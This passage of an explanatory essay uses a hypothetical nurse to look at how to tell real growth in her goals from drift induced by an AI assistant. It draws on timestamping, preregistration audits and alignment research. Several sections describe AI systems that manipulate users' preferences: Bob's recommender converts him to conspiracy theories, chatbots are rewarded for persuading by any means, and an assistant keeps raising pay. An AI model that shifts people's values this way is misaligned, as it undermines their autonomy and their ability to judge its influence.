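A tree would be useful if she wanted to show someone part of the page. Suppose the page has four entries, on her target, her reasons, the obstacles she expects and her debts. She hashes them like the four certificates and timestamps the root. In October she can show her sister the reasons, along with the two hashes needed to rebuild the root, and her sister can confirm that this entry was there in January without reading about the debts. Each entry needs its own random value hashed with it, or her sister could guess what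 a hidden entry says and check the guess against its hash.

The hash will match only if the file stays exactly as it was. If Lena opens it in a word processor and saves it, the program may change hidden formatting, so the hash won't match even though every word is the same. A plain text file that she never edits avoids most of these false alarms. She can't use the hash to find out what changed or to recover the original, so she should keep a second copy.

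### What a matching hash proves

If the hash matches and the timestamp is valid, this exact text existed by the date on the receipt and nobody has altered it since. The timestamp doesn't show when she wrote the text, which could have been that morning or two years earlier.

The receipt doesn't show who wrote the page. Lena's partner or a chatbot could have typed it. If autocomplete swayed her ratings, the timestamp preserves the swayed ratings and makes a contaminated baseline look more official than it should. Certificate Transparency has the same limit, since a log can correctly store a certificate that no authority should have issued.

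It also doesn't show that she meant what she wrote. She might have written the page to please her sister, or copied it from a nursing school's brochure.

A timestamp also can't show that there was only one page. In January Lena could write one page saying she wants to stay on the ward and another saying she wants to leave, and get a valid timestamp for each. In October she could show whichever suited her and delete the other. A public registry, like those in which researchers list their study plans, makes this harder because other people can see how many entries someone has made. Linking the entries in a chain also helps, but only if somebody else knows where the chain starts.

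Lena has little reason to cheat like this if she is the only reader. She is more likely to write two honest drafts and, in October, remember one much more fondly than the other. She can avoid the problem by writing on the page how many versions exist and where she put them.

### Paper, friends and lawyers

People kept dated statements long before hashes existed, and most of the old methods still work. The table compares them with an assistant's memory and a timestamped file.

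| Where the January page is | Could Lena alter it unnoticed? | How she might lose it | Who else might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's memory | Yes, and the assistant could too | The assistant updates it, or she loses her account | The assistant uses it |
| File on her own device | Yes | The laptop breaks or someone steals it | Anyone who can unlock the device |
| Sealed envelope at home | Yes, by replacing it | She moves house or throws it out | Anyone willing to open it |
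| Sealed envelope with a friend | Only with the friend's help | The friend mislays it or they fall out | The friend, though a torn flap would show it |
| Email to a friend | Not the friend's copy | Both of them delete it | The friend, and any assistant connected to either inbox |
| Lawyer | Only with the lawyer's help | The firm closes or mislays the file | The lawyer, who has a duty of confidentiality |
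| Own file with a timestamped hash | No | She loses the file or the random value | Anyone who can unlock the device |

If Lena signs across the flap of a sealed envelope, she can see later whether anyone has opened it. But if she keeps it in her own drawer, she could still write a new page, seal it in a new envelope and put January's date on it. Posting the envelope to herself adds little, because the postmark dates only the envelope, which she could have posted empty and unsealed. An envelope kept at a friend's house is much better evidence, because Lena can't swap it without asking.

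If Lena emails her January page to a friend, she gets a dated copy in someone else's account with little effort, but assistants may read email. OpenAI lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT's memory can draw on. Google's Personal Intelligence gives Gemini access to a user's Gmail, Drive and photos if they opt in. So even if Lena decides to keep the page from her assistant, she could still give it access by connecting her inbox. Photographing the page could have the same result if her phone copies pictures to a connected photo library. As Google described it in March 2026, undoing this requires deleting the chats that mention the information and disconnecting the app it came from.

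A hash works well with email for this reason. Lena could send her friend only the 64 characters, with the subject line "Please keep this". The friend's inbox then holds a dated copy of the hash. If the page includes a random value, neither the friend nor any assistant connected to the inbox can learn what the page says. As long as Lena trusts her friend, she gets most of the benefit of a timestamping service without having to find one.

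A lawyer can reliably date the record and keep it confidential, but charges a fee. The fee might be reasonable for a precommitment statement that other people are supposed to act on, but it is hard to justify for a page that Lena may reread once and put back.

### Loss, deletion and pressure

Lena is more likely to lose the page than to have an enemy rewrite it. Suppose a single copy has a 5% chance of going missing before October. If she keeps a second copy in another building, with the same independent risk, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A timestamp doesn't reduce that risk, and it adds another way to fail if she forgets to back up the random value.

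She may also want to destroy the page, since it might mention something about her health or her marriage that she no longer wants anyone to find. She can shred paper in seconds. If she has emailed the text, she depends on her friend to delete it, and even then copies may remain in backups. European data protection law gives her a right to ask companies to erase her personal data in many situations, but it generally doesn't cover a friend's private correspondence.

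An append-only log is even worse for deletion, because removing an entry breaks every later hash that depends on it. She should therefore never publish the text in one. If she publishes only the hash and later destroys the page and the random value, nobody can recover what she wrote from the hash.

Strong proof can also be a disadvantage. Lena's page says that by spring she will probably want to leave. If her manager found it unsigned, she could call it an old draft, but a signed timestamp would make that explanation harder to believe. The danger is more serious for someone with a controlling partner, who might demand to read the page or force them to write a different one. A timestamp would make a page written under pressure look as authentic as a sincere one. Someone in that position may be safer keeping the page at a trusted friend's house, or having no page at all.

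### When the hash is worth the trouble

The choice depends mostly on who has to believe the record. If only Lena does, she is also the person most likely to alter it, perhaps by fixing a sentence in June that has started to embarrass her. A copy outside her reach would expose the change. She could write the page by hand, photocopy it, keep one copy at home and give the other to a friend in an envelope signed across the flap. In October, after writing her new answers, she would check that the two copies match. Like a helper who writes down her answers, the friend should have no stake in the decision.

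If she would rather type, saving the page as a text file and emailing its hash would take perhaps ten minutes more. This makes sense for someone who is comfortable with computers and doesn't want a friend to hold anything readable. For most other people, the extra steps are more likely to discourage them from writing the page than to protect it.

Cryptography becomes much more useful when readers have reason to distrust whoever holds the records. Suppose researchers ran the first trial of the full safeguard, with 1,000 people writing down their goals before using an assistant for a year. If an assistant company paid for the trial, outsiders might reasonably wonder whether anyone had edited the initial statements to make the drift look smaller. The researchers could hash all 1,000 pages into one Merkle tree and publish the root on the first day. Each participant would keep their page, its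 random value and an inclusion proof of at most ten hashes. A year later, any participant could check that their page in the study matched the one they wrote, without the researchers having to publish any of it.

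## Research plans registered in advance and later revised

A timestamp can show that Lena's January page is genuine, but she also needs to know what to do when she no longer agrees with it. Many researchers now practise *preregistration*, where they write down how they will run a study and lodge the plan with a third party before they see any data. They often face a similar problem when they later find that they can't or shouldn't follow the plan exactly.

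### Fitting the question to the result

Researchers make many small choices, such as how many people to recruit, which measurement to treat as the main one and which odd-looking answers to leave out. If they make them after seeing the data, they can pick whatever gives an interesting result.

Suppose a team tests a sleeping pill that does nothing and measures ten outcomes, such as hours slept and alertness the next morning. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant through luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team could then write the paper as though it had planned to focus on that outcome. Readers could detect the switch by comparing the paper with a plan dated before the data came in.

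Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, point out that seeing the data can influence researchers' choices even when they don't intend to hunt for a result. Lena could be influenced in the same way in October. If she has half decided to leave the ward, she may find it easy to believe that pay was always her main concern.

Preregistration seems to go with fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports in psychology had positive results, against 96% of papers without preregistration. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so part of the gap may come from disappointing results that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Two other comparisons, which also covered ordinary preregistration, found smaller gaps (64% against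 79%, and 48% against 66%). Researchers choose whether to register, so none of these figures isolates the effect of having a plan.

### Departures that nobody mentioned

Claesen and colleagues checked how closely researchers followed their plans. They took every article that the journal *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017, a total of 23 articles with 38 plans. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because they couldn't clearly establish which document was the final version and seven because the plans left out basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

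They compared the remaining 27 plans with the published studies on six points, including the hypothesis, the sample size and the analysis. Two studies followed their plan on all six, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose, and nine of those disclosed none. Departures were most common in the analysis, which 18 studies changed.

Some of the changes were tiny. One team planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so in the article. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the researchers, some explained that a reviewer had suggested the change, that the plan contained a typing error or that the detail had seemed too trivial to report. The audit did not measure whether the departures affected any conclusions, and it covered one journal in the early years of preregistration, so practice may have improved since.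 But where a plan was vague, Claesen and colleagues assumed the researchers had followed it, which probably hid some departures.

Medicine has had registration for longer, and in many countries the law requires it for clinical trials. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined the outcomes reported in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Outcomes are what a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as pain or survival. The trials correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes in their original plans and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each trial also reported 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them as new. Researchers can have good reasons for changes they openly declare, and Goldacre and colleagues counted these as correct reporting, so the figures measure only undisclosed changes.

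The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials that needed one. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. Another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results. That may be true of a particular trial, but readers can only judge it if they know about the switch.

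All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes, and anyone could check the original plans. Lena could similarly write an excellent page in January, store it safely and never compare it with anything. She needs a date in her diary for the comparison and a fixed way of making it.

Claesen and colleagues had to drop some plans from their audit because they existed in several partly updated versions, which is another reason for Lena to mark one version of her page as the baseline. They also had trouble when researchers changed their terms, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias". For Lena, such a change may be informative. If "looking after people" in January has become "emotional labour" by October, she can ask where she picked up the new phrase.

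### How researchers should report a change

Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer a form for reporting departures from a plan. For each departure, researchers state what kind of change they made, why, and when. They copy the original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation.

Researchers who change their planned analysis before seeing any data can't have picked the new one for its result. Readers have more reason to be suspicious if the change came after the researchers learned what the planned analysis showed. Willroth and Atherton therefore advise researchers who already know the results to leave the registered plan as it is and report the change separately.

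The form has another section for *unregistered steps*, decisions that the plan didn't cover. A team might plan to take parents' education into account without specifying how to combine the mother's and the father's. Filling such a gap differs from changing one's mind, but it still lets the team choose a convenient answer. Researchers can avoid some gaps by planning for several possibilities. Lena could do this in January by writing "If I'm spending most of my shift on paperwork, I will look at other kinds of nursing."

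Willroth and Atherton consider a departure justifiable if the researchers had no choice or if it clearly improves the study. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* also argues that some departures make a conclusion more valid. Under the savings contracts, people paid a fine for any departure, whatever the reason, whereas a researcher who discloses a change may face no penalty. Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 psychology editors about how a departure would affect their opinion of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 when the researchers reported the departure and 1.3 when a reviewer had to discover it. They had emailed 170 editors, and those who replied may have favored preregistration more than the rest.

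### Lena's October review

The same questions work for a goal record. A review could go like this:

1. **Answer first.** With the assistant closed and the old page out of sight, she answers the January questions again and writes down the rating she thinks she gave then.
2. **Compare.** She opens the January page and marks every difference in the ratings, the order of priorities and the reasons.
3. **Explain.** For each difference that matters, she writes what changed, why, where the reason came from and when she first noticed it. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.
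4. **Add to the log.** She puts these notes in a *revision log*, a list of dated changes with reasons, and leaves the January page and all earlier entries as they are.
5. **Set the next date.** Three months is a reasonable default, but if she is about to make a decision, she might repeat the review in two weeks.

Her rating for staying in ward nursing falls from 6 to 3 in both histories. Here is what she might write in each.

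| | The ward has lost staff | The ward has hardly changed |
|---|---|---|
| January wording | "I like working out what a frightened patient needs." | "I like working out what a frightened patient needs." |
| Present view | "I still like it, but I hardly ever get to do it." | "I'm underpaid, and I've put off doing something about it." |
| Reason for the change | "People left in the spring, and I do far more paperwork." | "Agency nurses earn more, and so do nurses at the clinic." |
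| Where the reason came from | "The rota, and a visit to a friend in community nursing." | "Mostly the assistant. I can't remember who first brought up pay." |
| When I first wrote it down | "April, before I thought of leaving." | "Today, after I had started reading job adverts." |
| Not covered in January | "I had never considered community nursing." | "I didn't know what the clinic paid." |

The fifth row corresponds to the timing question on the researchers' form. Lena wrote down the staff shortage before she wanted to leave, so she can't have invented it to justify leaving. She may have thought of pay only once she was looking for a reason to leave. It could still be a good reason, and she needs a separate test to judge whether either change is legitimate. After finishing the entry, she can search her chat history for "pay" and "salary" to see who raised the subject first and how often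 it came up.

She should always compare her answers with January's as well as with the previous entry. Suppose her ratings in January, April, July and October are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Each drop is only one point, which she could easily dismiss as an off day. If she compared each rating only with the previous one, she might never notice that her rating had halved since January.

The third step is risky because explaining an answer can strengthen a person's belief in it, as the choice blindness experiments suggested. A persuasive paragraph about pay could entrench a view that Lena held only loosely. One or two plain sentences are enough, and she shouldn't ask the assistant to help write them.

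### Whether the job or the priorities changed

Willroth and Atherton recommend that researchers who change their analysis also report the result of the planned analysis where they can. Readers can then see how much the change affected the result. Lena can do something similar by judging her current job by her January priorities.

In the toy calculation from January, her overall rating was the average of her scores for the three features of her job that were on her mind. Suppose that in the first history the staff shortage has lowered her scores for patients, colleagues and skill, and she still thinks about these three. In the second, her scores are all unchanged, but she now thinks about skill, hours and pay.

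| | Patients | Colleagues | Skill | Hours | Pay | Rating by January priorities | Rating by October priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | – |
| October, ward has lost staff | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| October, ward has hardly changed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

In the first history, the job has got worse even by her original standards. In the second, it would still score a 6 by those standards, so the whole fall comes from a change in her priorities.

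In a real case, the assistant could also affect the scores themselves. If she has come to see her work as unpaid emotional labour, she might lower her score for patients from 7 to 4 even though the ward hasn't changed. The job would then wrongly appear to have got somewhat worse. A written description of what each score means, like the one for her ward rating, would help her notice this.

### When giving up a goal is right

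People are sometimes better off dropping a goal, though a log full of explanations could make every change look like a lapse. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003) argue in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* that giving up a goal that is out of reach is as important as persistence. They distinguish disengagement, which means withdrawing effort and commitment, from reengagement, which means finding and pursuing another worthwhile goal. Disengagement spares people repeated failure and frees time and energy, while reengagement gives them a new sense of purpose.

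They tested this with questionnaires in three small studies of 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People rated statements such as "It's easy for me to stop thinking about the goal and let it go." Students who said they let go easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. So did those who readily took up new goals, and they also had a stronger sense of purpose. But the students answered everything in a single session, so people under less stress may find it easier to let go.

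The average benefit of letting go of goals appears to be small. In *Goal adjustment capacities and health*, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2017) pooled 33 samples and found that better psychological health was linked to letting go of goals (disengagement) at 0.07 and to taking up new ones (reengagement) at 0.17. At this size, the values are close to correlations. Among people at risk of depression, those who disengaged more easily had slightly more depressive symptoms, while those who took up new goals had fewer.

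Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 235 studies on goal adjustment. Disengaging from goals was associated with less distress (a correlation of −0.12) but no greater wellbeing, and with less progress towards goals (−0.13). Reengaging with goals was associated with greater wellbeing (0.26). Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate, partly because only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or were experiments.

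If Lena gives up a goal, her log entry should also say what she will pursue instead. In the first history, she could leave the ward and keep her reason for working there, since community nursing might give her more time with frightened patients. In the second, the research gives her less guidance because most of it concerns goals that people can no longer reach, and she could still have the job she described in January. Having a new goal also doesn't settle whether she should give up the old one, since a better-paid post at the clinic is a new goal too.

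Recent setbacks belong in the log too. Theobald et al. (2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. If Lena failed the palliative care course in September, the failure may explain part of the fall to 3, regardless of what the assistant said about pay.

### How a life differs from a study

A study has a fixed question, and researchers who become interested in a different one can register a new study, but Lena's questions may stop being the right ones while the answers still affect her life. If her father falls ill in August and she needs to live near him, her rating for ward nursing may no longer matter. So she should begin each review with an open question, such as "What matters most to me now?", before she reads the January list.

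A study also has a clear moment when the results come in. Lena learns about the ward one shift at a time, so the dates in her log can only roughly separate what she believed before the evidence from what she believed after it.

Researchers also have outside readers, although the audits suggest that they often don't check. Lena has no outside readers, but if she is willing to share her answers, she could ask the friend who keeps her second copy to read both sets and point out differences she has missed.

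A registered plan has a special status because the researchers wrote it before the data could influence them. Lena wrote her January page before the assistant could influence her, but also before she learned whatever the year has taught her about the ward. A researcher who abandons a plan owes readers a justification, but Lena can write "I don't know why, but I no longer want this", date the entry and still hand in her notice.

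## Tests for telling growth from induced drift

Lena can keep an honest revision log and still not know whether to trust her change of mind. Whether the assistant caused the change is a separate question from whether the change is legitimate. A good teacher changes what pupils care about, and few people object. A nurse can gradually come to care only about money without ever using an AI assistant.

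Any proposed test should be able to distinguish Lena's two histories, the one with the staff shortage and the one in which the assistant keeps bringing up pay. Her rating falls equally in both, so a test has to use something besides the rating.

### Three verdicts on one change

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, which is harder if the systems also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

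In the standard model of a program that makes decisions, each action leads to a new situation and earns a reward, a number for how good the step was. The rule for awarding these numbers never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change with the person. At each step t, the person has a *cognitive state* θₜ (theta), which includes preferences but also beliefs and moods. A person in state θ would give an action the score R_θ. The assistant's action can affect both the world and the person's next cognitive state, through a transition function:

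T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world will be in state s and the person in state θ at the next step, given where both are now and the assistant's action a.

In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he believes the theories, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown them at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he recovers. The table adds up his ratings over three steps.

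| Who does the scoring | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The initial Bob doesn't want any of it, but the final Bob thinks it was the best thing the system could have done. In the pay history, Lena would probably object in January to a hundred evenings about salaries, but by October she might be grateful for them.

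The middle row also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so a system that maximised this total would leave him alone unless it planned at least three steps ahead. But short-sighted systems have other faults. One that looks only one step ahead would choose clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the user loses trust only later.

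Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose among these judges, usually without meaning to. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the middle row. Chatbots that learn from people's comparisons of finished replies are closer to the bottom row, and this training rewards them for winning people over by any means that work. The team compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either permitted influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be very useful.

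### The trouble with trusting January

Lena's January self may be a poor judge even though the assistant had not yet influenced her, because people can start out wrong. If Bob had already been a believer at the first step, a system that served his initial preferences would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he first uses a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns.

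Helping a person reach their initial goals can even lead them to regret it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. On her January page, Lena asks for help finishing the palliative care course. If the course showed her that she finds work with dying patients unbearable, the assistant would have changed her mind by doing what she asked.

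A result from July 2026 puts a figure on the cost of looking backwards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person's values V, the values that would suit their current circumstances E, and the assistant's picture of the person's values M:

- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from circumstances at rate w, and the assistant pulls them towards its picture of them with strength α. The assistant updates that picture at rate λ, so it is always somewhat out of date. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

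(α + λ) / (λw) × v

With the paper's default values for learning (w = 0.05) and updating (λ = 0.1), someone whose assistant exerts no pull lags by 20 steps' worth of change. The default pull of α = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40, and any increase in α lengthens it. Tomašev and colleagues interpret this as the result of a system learning only from past preferences, which gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

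This is algebra and simulation, with no data from people. The model assumes that circumstances always point towards values worth having, so it counts every lag as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift. In the staff-shortage history, an assistant that kept reminding Lena how much she loved the ward would delay a lesson she needed to learn, whereas in the pay history the same reminders might protect her.

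Lena's January page has less of this problem than an assistant's memory, because she seldom opens it. The model also suggests that a person and an assistant can agree so closely that the person keeps relying on it even as their views stop matching the world, which Tomašev and colleagues call a *trust trap*. If the assistant's picture of Lena in October matches her own, that is no evidence that she changed for good reasons.

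### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula could settle the matter from preferences alone, even one that combined the preferences of a person's different selves instead of relying on a single self to judge. They show why with the example of Diana, who is scrolling through bad news on her couch.

An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has exactly the same numbers. Yet many people would favor Diana's preferences after her change and Bob's preferences before his. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

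One could object that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether exercise does Diana good. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they think it would be very hard in practice to identify and measure everything relevant. The numbers for Lena's two drops from 6 to 3 also leave out such facts, though her written reasons supply some of them.

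The most cautious of the eight objectives avoids choosing a judge. It permits a course of action π only if every possible self likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

Here EU is the total score a person in state θ would expect to give. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes, so the trainer would never be allowed to nudge.

Lena could apply the idea to her own decision by asking whether her January and October priorities give her job the same rating, as in her October review. That comparison separated the two histories, but nearly every real change in priorities would also fail it, such as that of a nurse who has a child and now cares more about being home in the evening. Matching ratings are therefore good evidence that a change is sound, but Lena needs another test if the ratings differ.

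### Limits on what an assistant may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will influence people and try to set limits on how. They describe preferences as having layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. An assistant may try to improve a person's life only in ways that keep certain quantities small. Three of these are relevant to Lena:

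| Limit | Quantity | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | J_coh = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) | Conflict between layers, added up over time. If γ is below 1, later conflict counts for less. |
| Reflective endorsement | J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) | How dissatisfied the person's final self, θ_T, is with the whole path τ that led there. |
| Bounded influence | J_inf = Σ Δₜ, where Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) | The distance between the preferences expected with the assistant (π) and those expected under a reference policy (π₀), added up over time. |

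Each total has a maximum, and so does the distance Δₜ at every step. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the maximums, the distance measures and the reference policy. They designed the limits for systems, but Lena could adapt each one into a test to try on herself.

**Coherence.** One way to measure conflict is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. After a night shift in January, Lena's short-term wants might rank the clinic first, community nursing second and the ward last. Her values rank them in the opposite order, so all three pairs are reversed and the conflict is 3. By October in the pay history, both layers put the clinic first and the ward last. The conflict is now 0, so the assistant's influence has made her perfectly coherent. In the staff-shortage history, she still loves the work she is planning to leave, so some conflict remains and the pay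 history looks healthier on this measure.

**Endorsement.** A successful influence can also produce the approval that is meant to justify it, as when Bob the believer approves of everything that made him a believer. Sharma and colleagues face a similar difficulty in the guide their model used to rate conversations. Its signs of distorted values include a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position, resenting having deferred to the AI, or adopting its moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it. The user also has to connect the regret to something the AI said or did. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but someone whom the influence had completely won over would show none of these signs. Regret would therefore give Lena some evidence that she had drifted, but a lack of regret would be very weak evidence that she had grown.

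Lena's verdict also depends on when she gives it. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed end date for simplicity, but mention requiring approval over a longer period instead. The longer period would help if the influence fades, for example if Lena is happy with her decision in October and baffled by it the following spring.

**Size and speed.** Suppose similar nurses without an assistant average 6, 6, 5 and 5 in January, April, July and October. The table compares these averages with two versions of Lena's fall, one slow and one sudden.

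| | January | April | July | October | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar nurses | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Lena, slow fall | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Lena, sudden fall | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

With a maximum total of 3, the slow fall fails and the sudden one passes. With a maximum of 1 at each step, both fail in October. Kanwal and Tran describe the second maximum as a limit on speed, but as written it limits the distance from the reference at each date, no matter how quickly that distance grew. Their formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages over many ways things could have gone, so it isn't designed to judge one person's record.

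A limit on how much or how fast a person's goals change can mistake growth for drift, however the change is measured. Suppose the assistant suggests in September that Lena spend a day with a community nurse, and she comes home certain that she wants that job. The assistant has caused a large and sudden change, but she made up her mind by watching the work. The test would flag this change, yet it would miss a push from the assistant towards valuing pay if the effect was small enough to stay within the limit.

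Kanwal and Tran add that an assistant should not make the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. The pay history may well meet this requirement, since every salary figure was correct. They also want assistants to keep a person's options open when it is unclear what the person wants. Lena could do this herself by working a few shifts at the clinic, if her contract allows it, before giving up her post.

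### The Lena who never used an assistant

Any claim that the assistant changed Lena involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe both. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence: a system influences someone if their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing.

Similar nurses who don't use the assistant are a rough substitute. If they fell by 1 point on average and Lena fell by 3, about 2 points of her fall are unexplained. The assistant might account for them, but so might a difficult manager or a conversation with her sister. She may also simply differ from the average. If the other nurses' changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 9 in 100 of them would fall by 3 or more.

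A randomised trial, like the autocomplete experiments, would solve part of this problem by measuring the assistant's average effect. If scores fell by an average of 2 points among nurses with an assistant and 1 point among those without, the average effect would be a fall of 1 point. But the trial would not show how much of the fall in Lena's score the assistant caused.

Some of the difference may also be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences over time from illegitimate changes and from instability. It concludes that an AI system can't respond properly without understanding the mechanism behind a change, since it should follow a considered revision but smooth out random variation. Lena can estimate her own noise from the two sets of answers she wrote a week apart in January, but the mechanism behind a change is harder to find.

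Lena could try not using the assistant for a month. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which giving up Facebook reduced people's political polarisation and increased their reported well-being. If Lena's rating rose from 3 to 5, she would have reason to suspect the assistant's influence. But a quiet month on the ward could also raise her rating, and if it stayed at 3, the influence might have lasted.

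Even with perfect data, someone would have to choose a reference to compare the assistant with. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Lena, the reference could be no advice at all, a careers adviser, or the colleagues she would otherwise have complained to on her breaks. If those colleagues constantly talk about pay, the assistant may have changed nothing compared with them.

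The reference path can also be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how willing they are to stand up for themselves. Perhaps Lena and her colleagues learned early that a good nurse doesn't ask about money. Their average would then reflect that lesson, and the 2 unexplained points might come from Lena taking her own interests seriously for the first time. Measuring her distance from the reference can't distinguish that change from drift.

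### Whether she accepts how it happened

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Their lack of resistance must not result from something that prevented them from reflecting, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

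This differs from final endorsement because people can approve of a result but reject how they reached it, or the reverse. Suppose Lena searches her chat history and finds that pay came up on 48 of 60 evenings and her patients on 3. She might think, "I needed somebody to keep saying it." Or she might feel tricked, even though she still wants to leave. On Christman's view, her wish to leave is legitimate in the first case and doubtful in the second.

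Bob would probably say he was glad somebody had opened his eyes. Christman's condition about reflection exists for cases like his, but it is hard to check because someone has to decide whether the influence has damaged the judgment that now approves of it. Lena can't settle that in October just by thinking harder.

Lena's January page can help tell growth from drift if it says which kinds of influence she would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly represent a preference about being influenced, and suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another. Lena can do this in two sentences: "I'd be happy to change my mind because of something I see at work or hear from people who do the job. I wouldn't want to change it because one subject kept coming up."

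Lena wrote that standard in January, before the assistant could influence her. The staff-shortage history meets it and the pay history does not. This is only evidence, though, because she might have been wrong to dismiss repetition, since people sometimes need to hear an unwelcome truth many times.

### Values she does not have yet

Rules written in advance are least reliable for changes a person can't imagine beforehand. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards values they don't yet have. Someone might take a music class because they want to love classical music, even though it bores them now. They can't fully explain why it is worth loving, because they would have to love it already to see why. Callard calls their reasons *proleptic*, meaning they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet grasp. Until then, the student may need a cruder motive, such as a good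 mark, to stay awake.

Aspiration usually involves conflict between old values and new ones, so a strict coherence limit would penalise it. Lena can also record an aspiration on her January page. If she writes "I want to become someone who can sit with a dying patient without looking for an excuse to leave", a later change in that direction matches a wish she had before she used the assistant. She had no such wish to care more about pay. But much growth comes without aspiration, including everything she learns from the staff shortage. An assistant can also suggest an aspiration, and a date shows only whether the aspiration or the change came first.

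L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a child, that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. A person can't choose such an experience by estimating how much they will enjoy it, because they don't know what it will be like and their tastes may change. Paul suggests that they can choose based on whether they want to discover what it will be like and who they will become. Tomašev and colleagues use her argument to warn that an assistant that anchors people to their present values might keep them from such experiences.

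This limits the authority of the January page. If Lena nurses a patient through the last week of life in June, she wrote her January opinion of palliative care without that experience. In October, she can also ask whether she has lived through anything new. In the staff-shortage history, she has worked understaffed shifts and watched a community nurse at work, whereas in the pay history she has mostly had conversations. First-hand experience gives her a source of reasons other than the assistant. It isn't decisive, because people can also learn from conversation, and a harmful experience can transform someone too.

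In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should choose when their values change over time. He argues that a rational choice gives some weight to the values of past, present and future selves. If Lena scored staying and moving to the clinic, then guessed how she would score them next year, his view would have her give some weight to both sets of scores.

| | January score | October score | Next year (guess) | Total with weights 20%, 50%, 30% | Total with weights 50%, 30%, 20% |
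|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ward | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Move to the clinic | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

She should leave under one set of weights and stay under the other, so most of the dispute is now about the weights. The comparison also requires the scores to mean the same thing in each column, which is a strong assumption if her standards have shifted.

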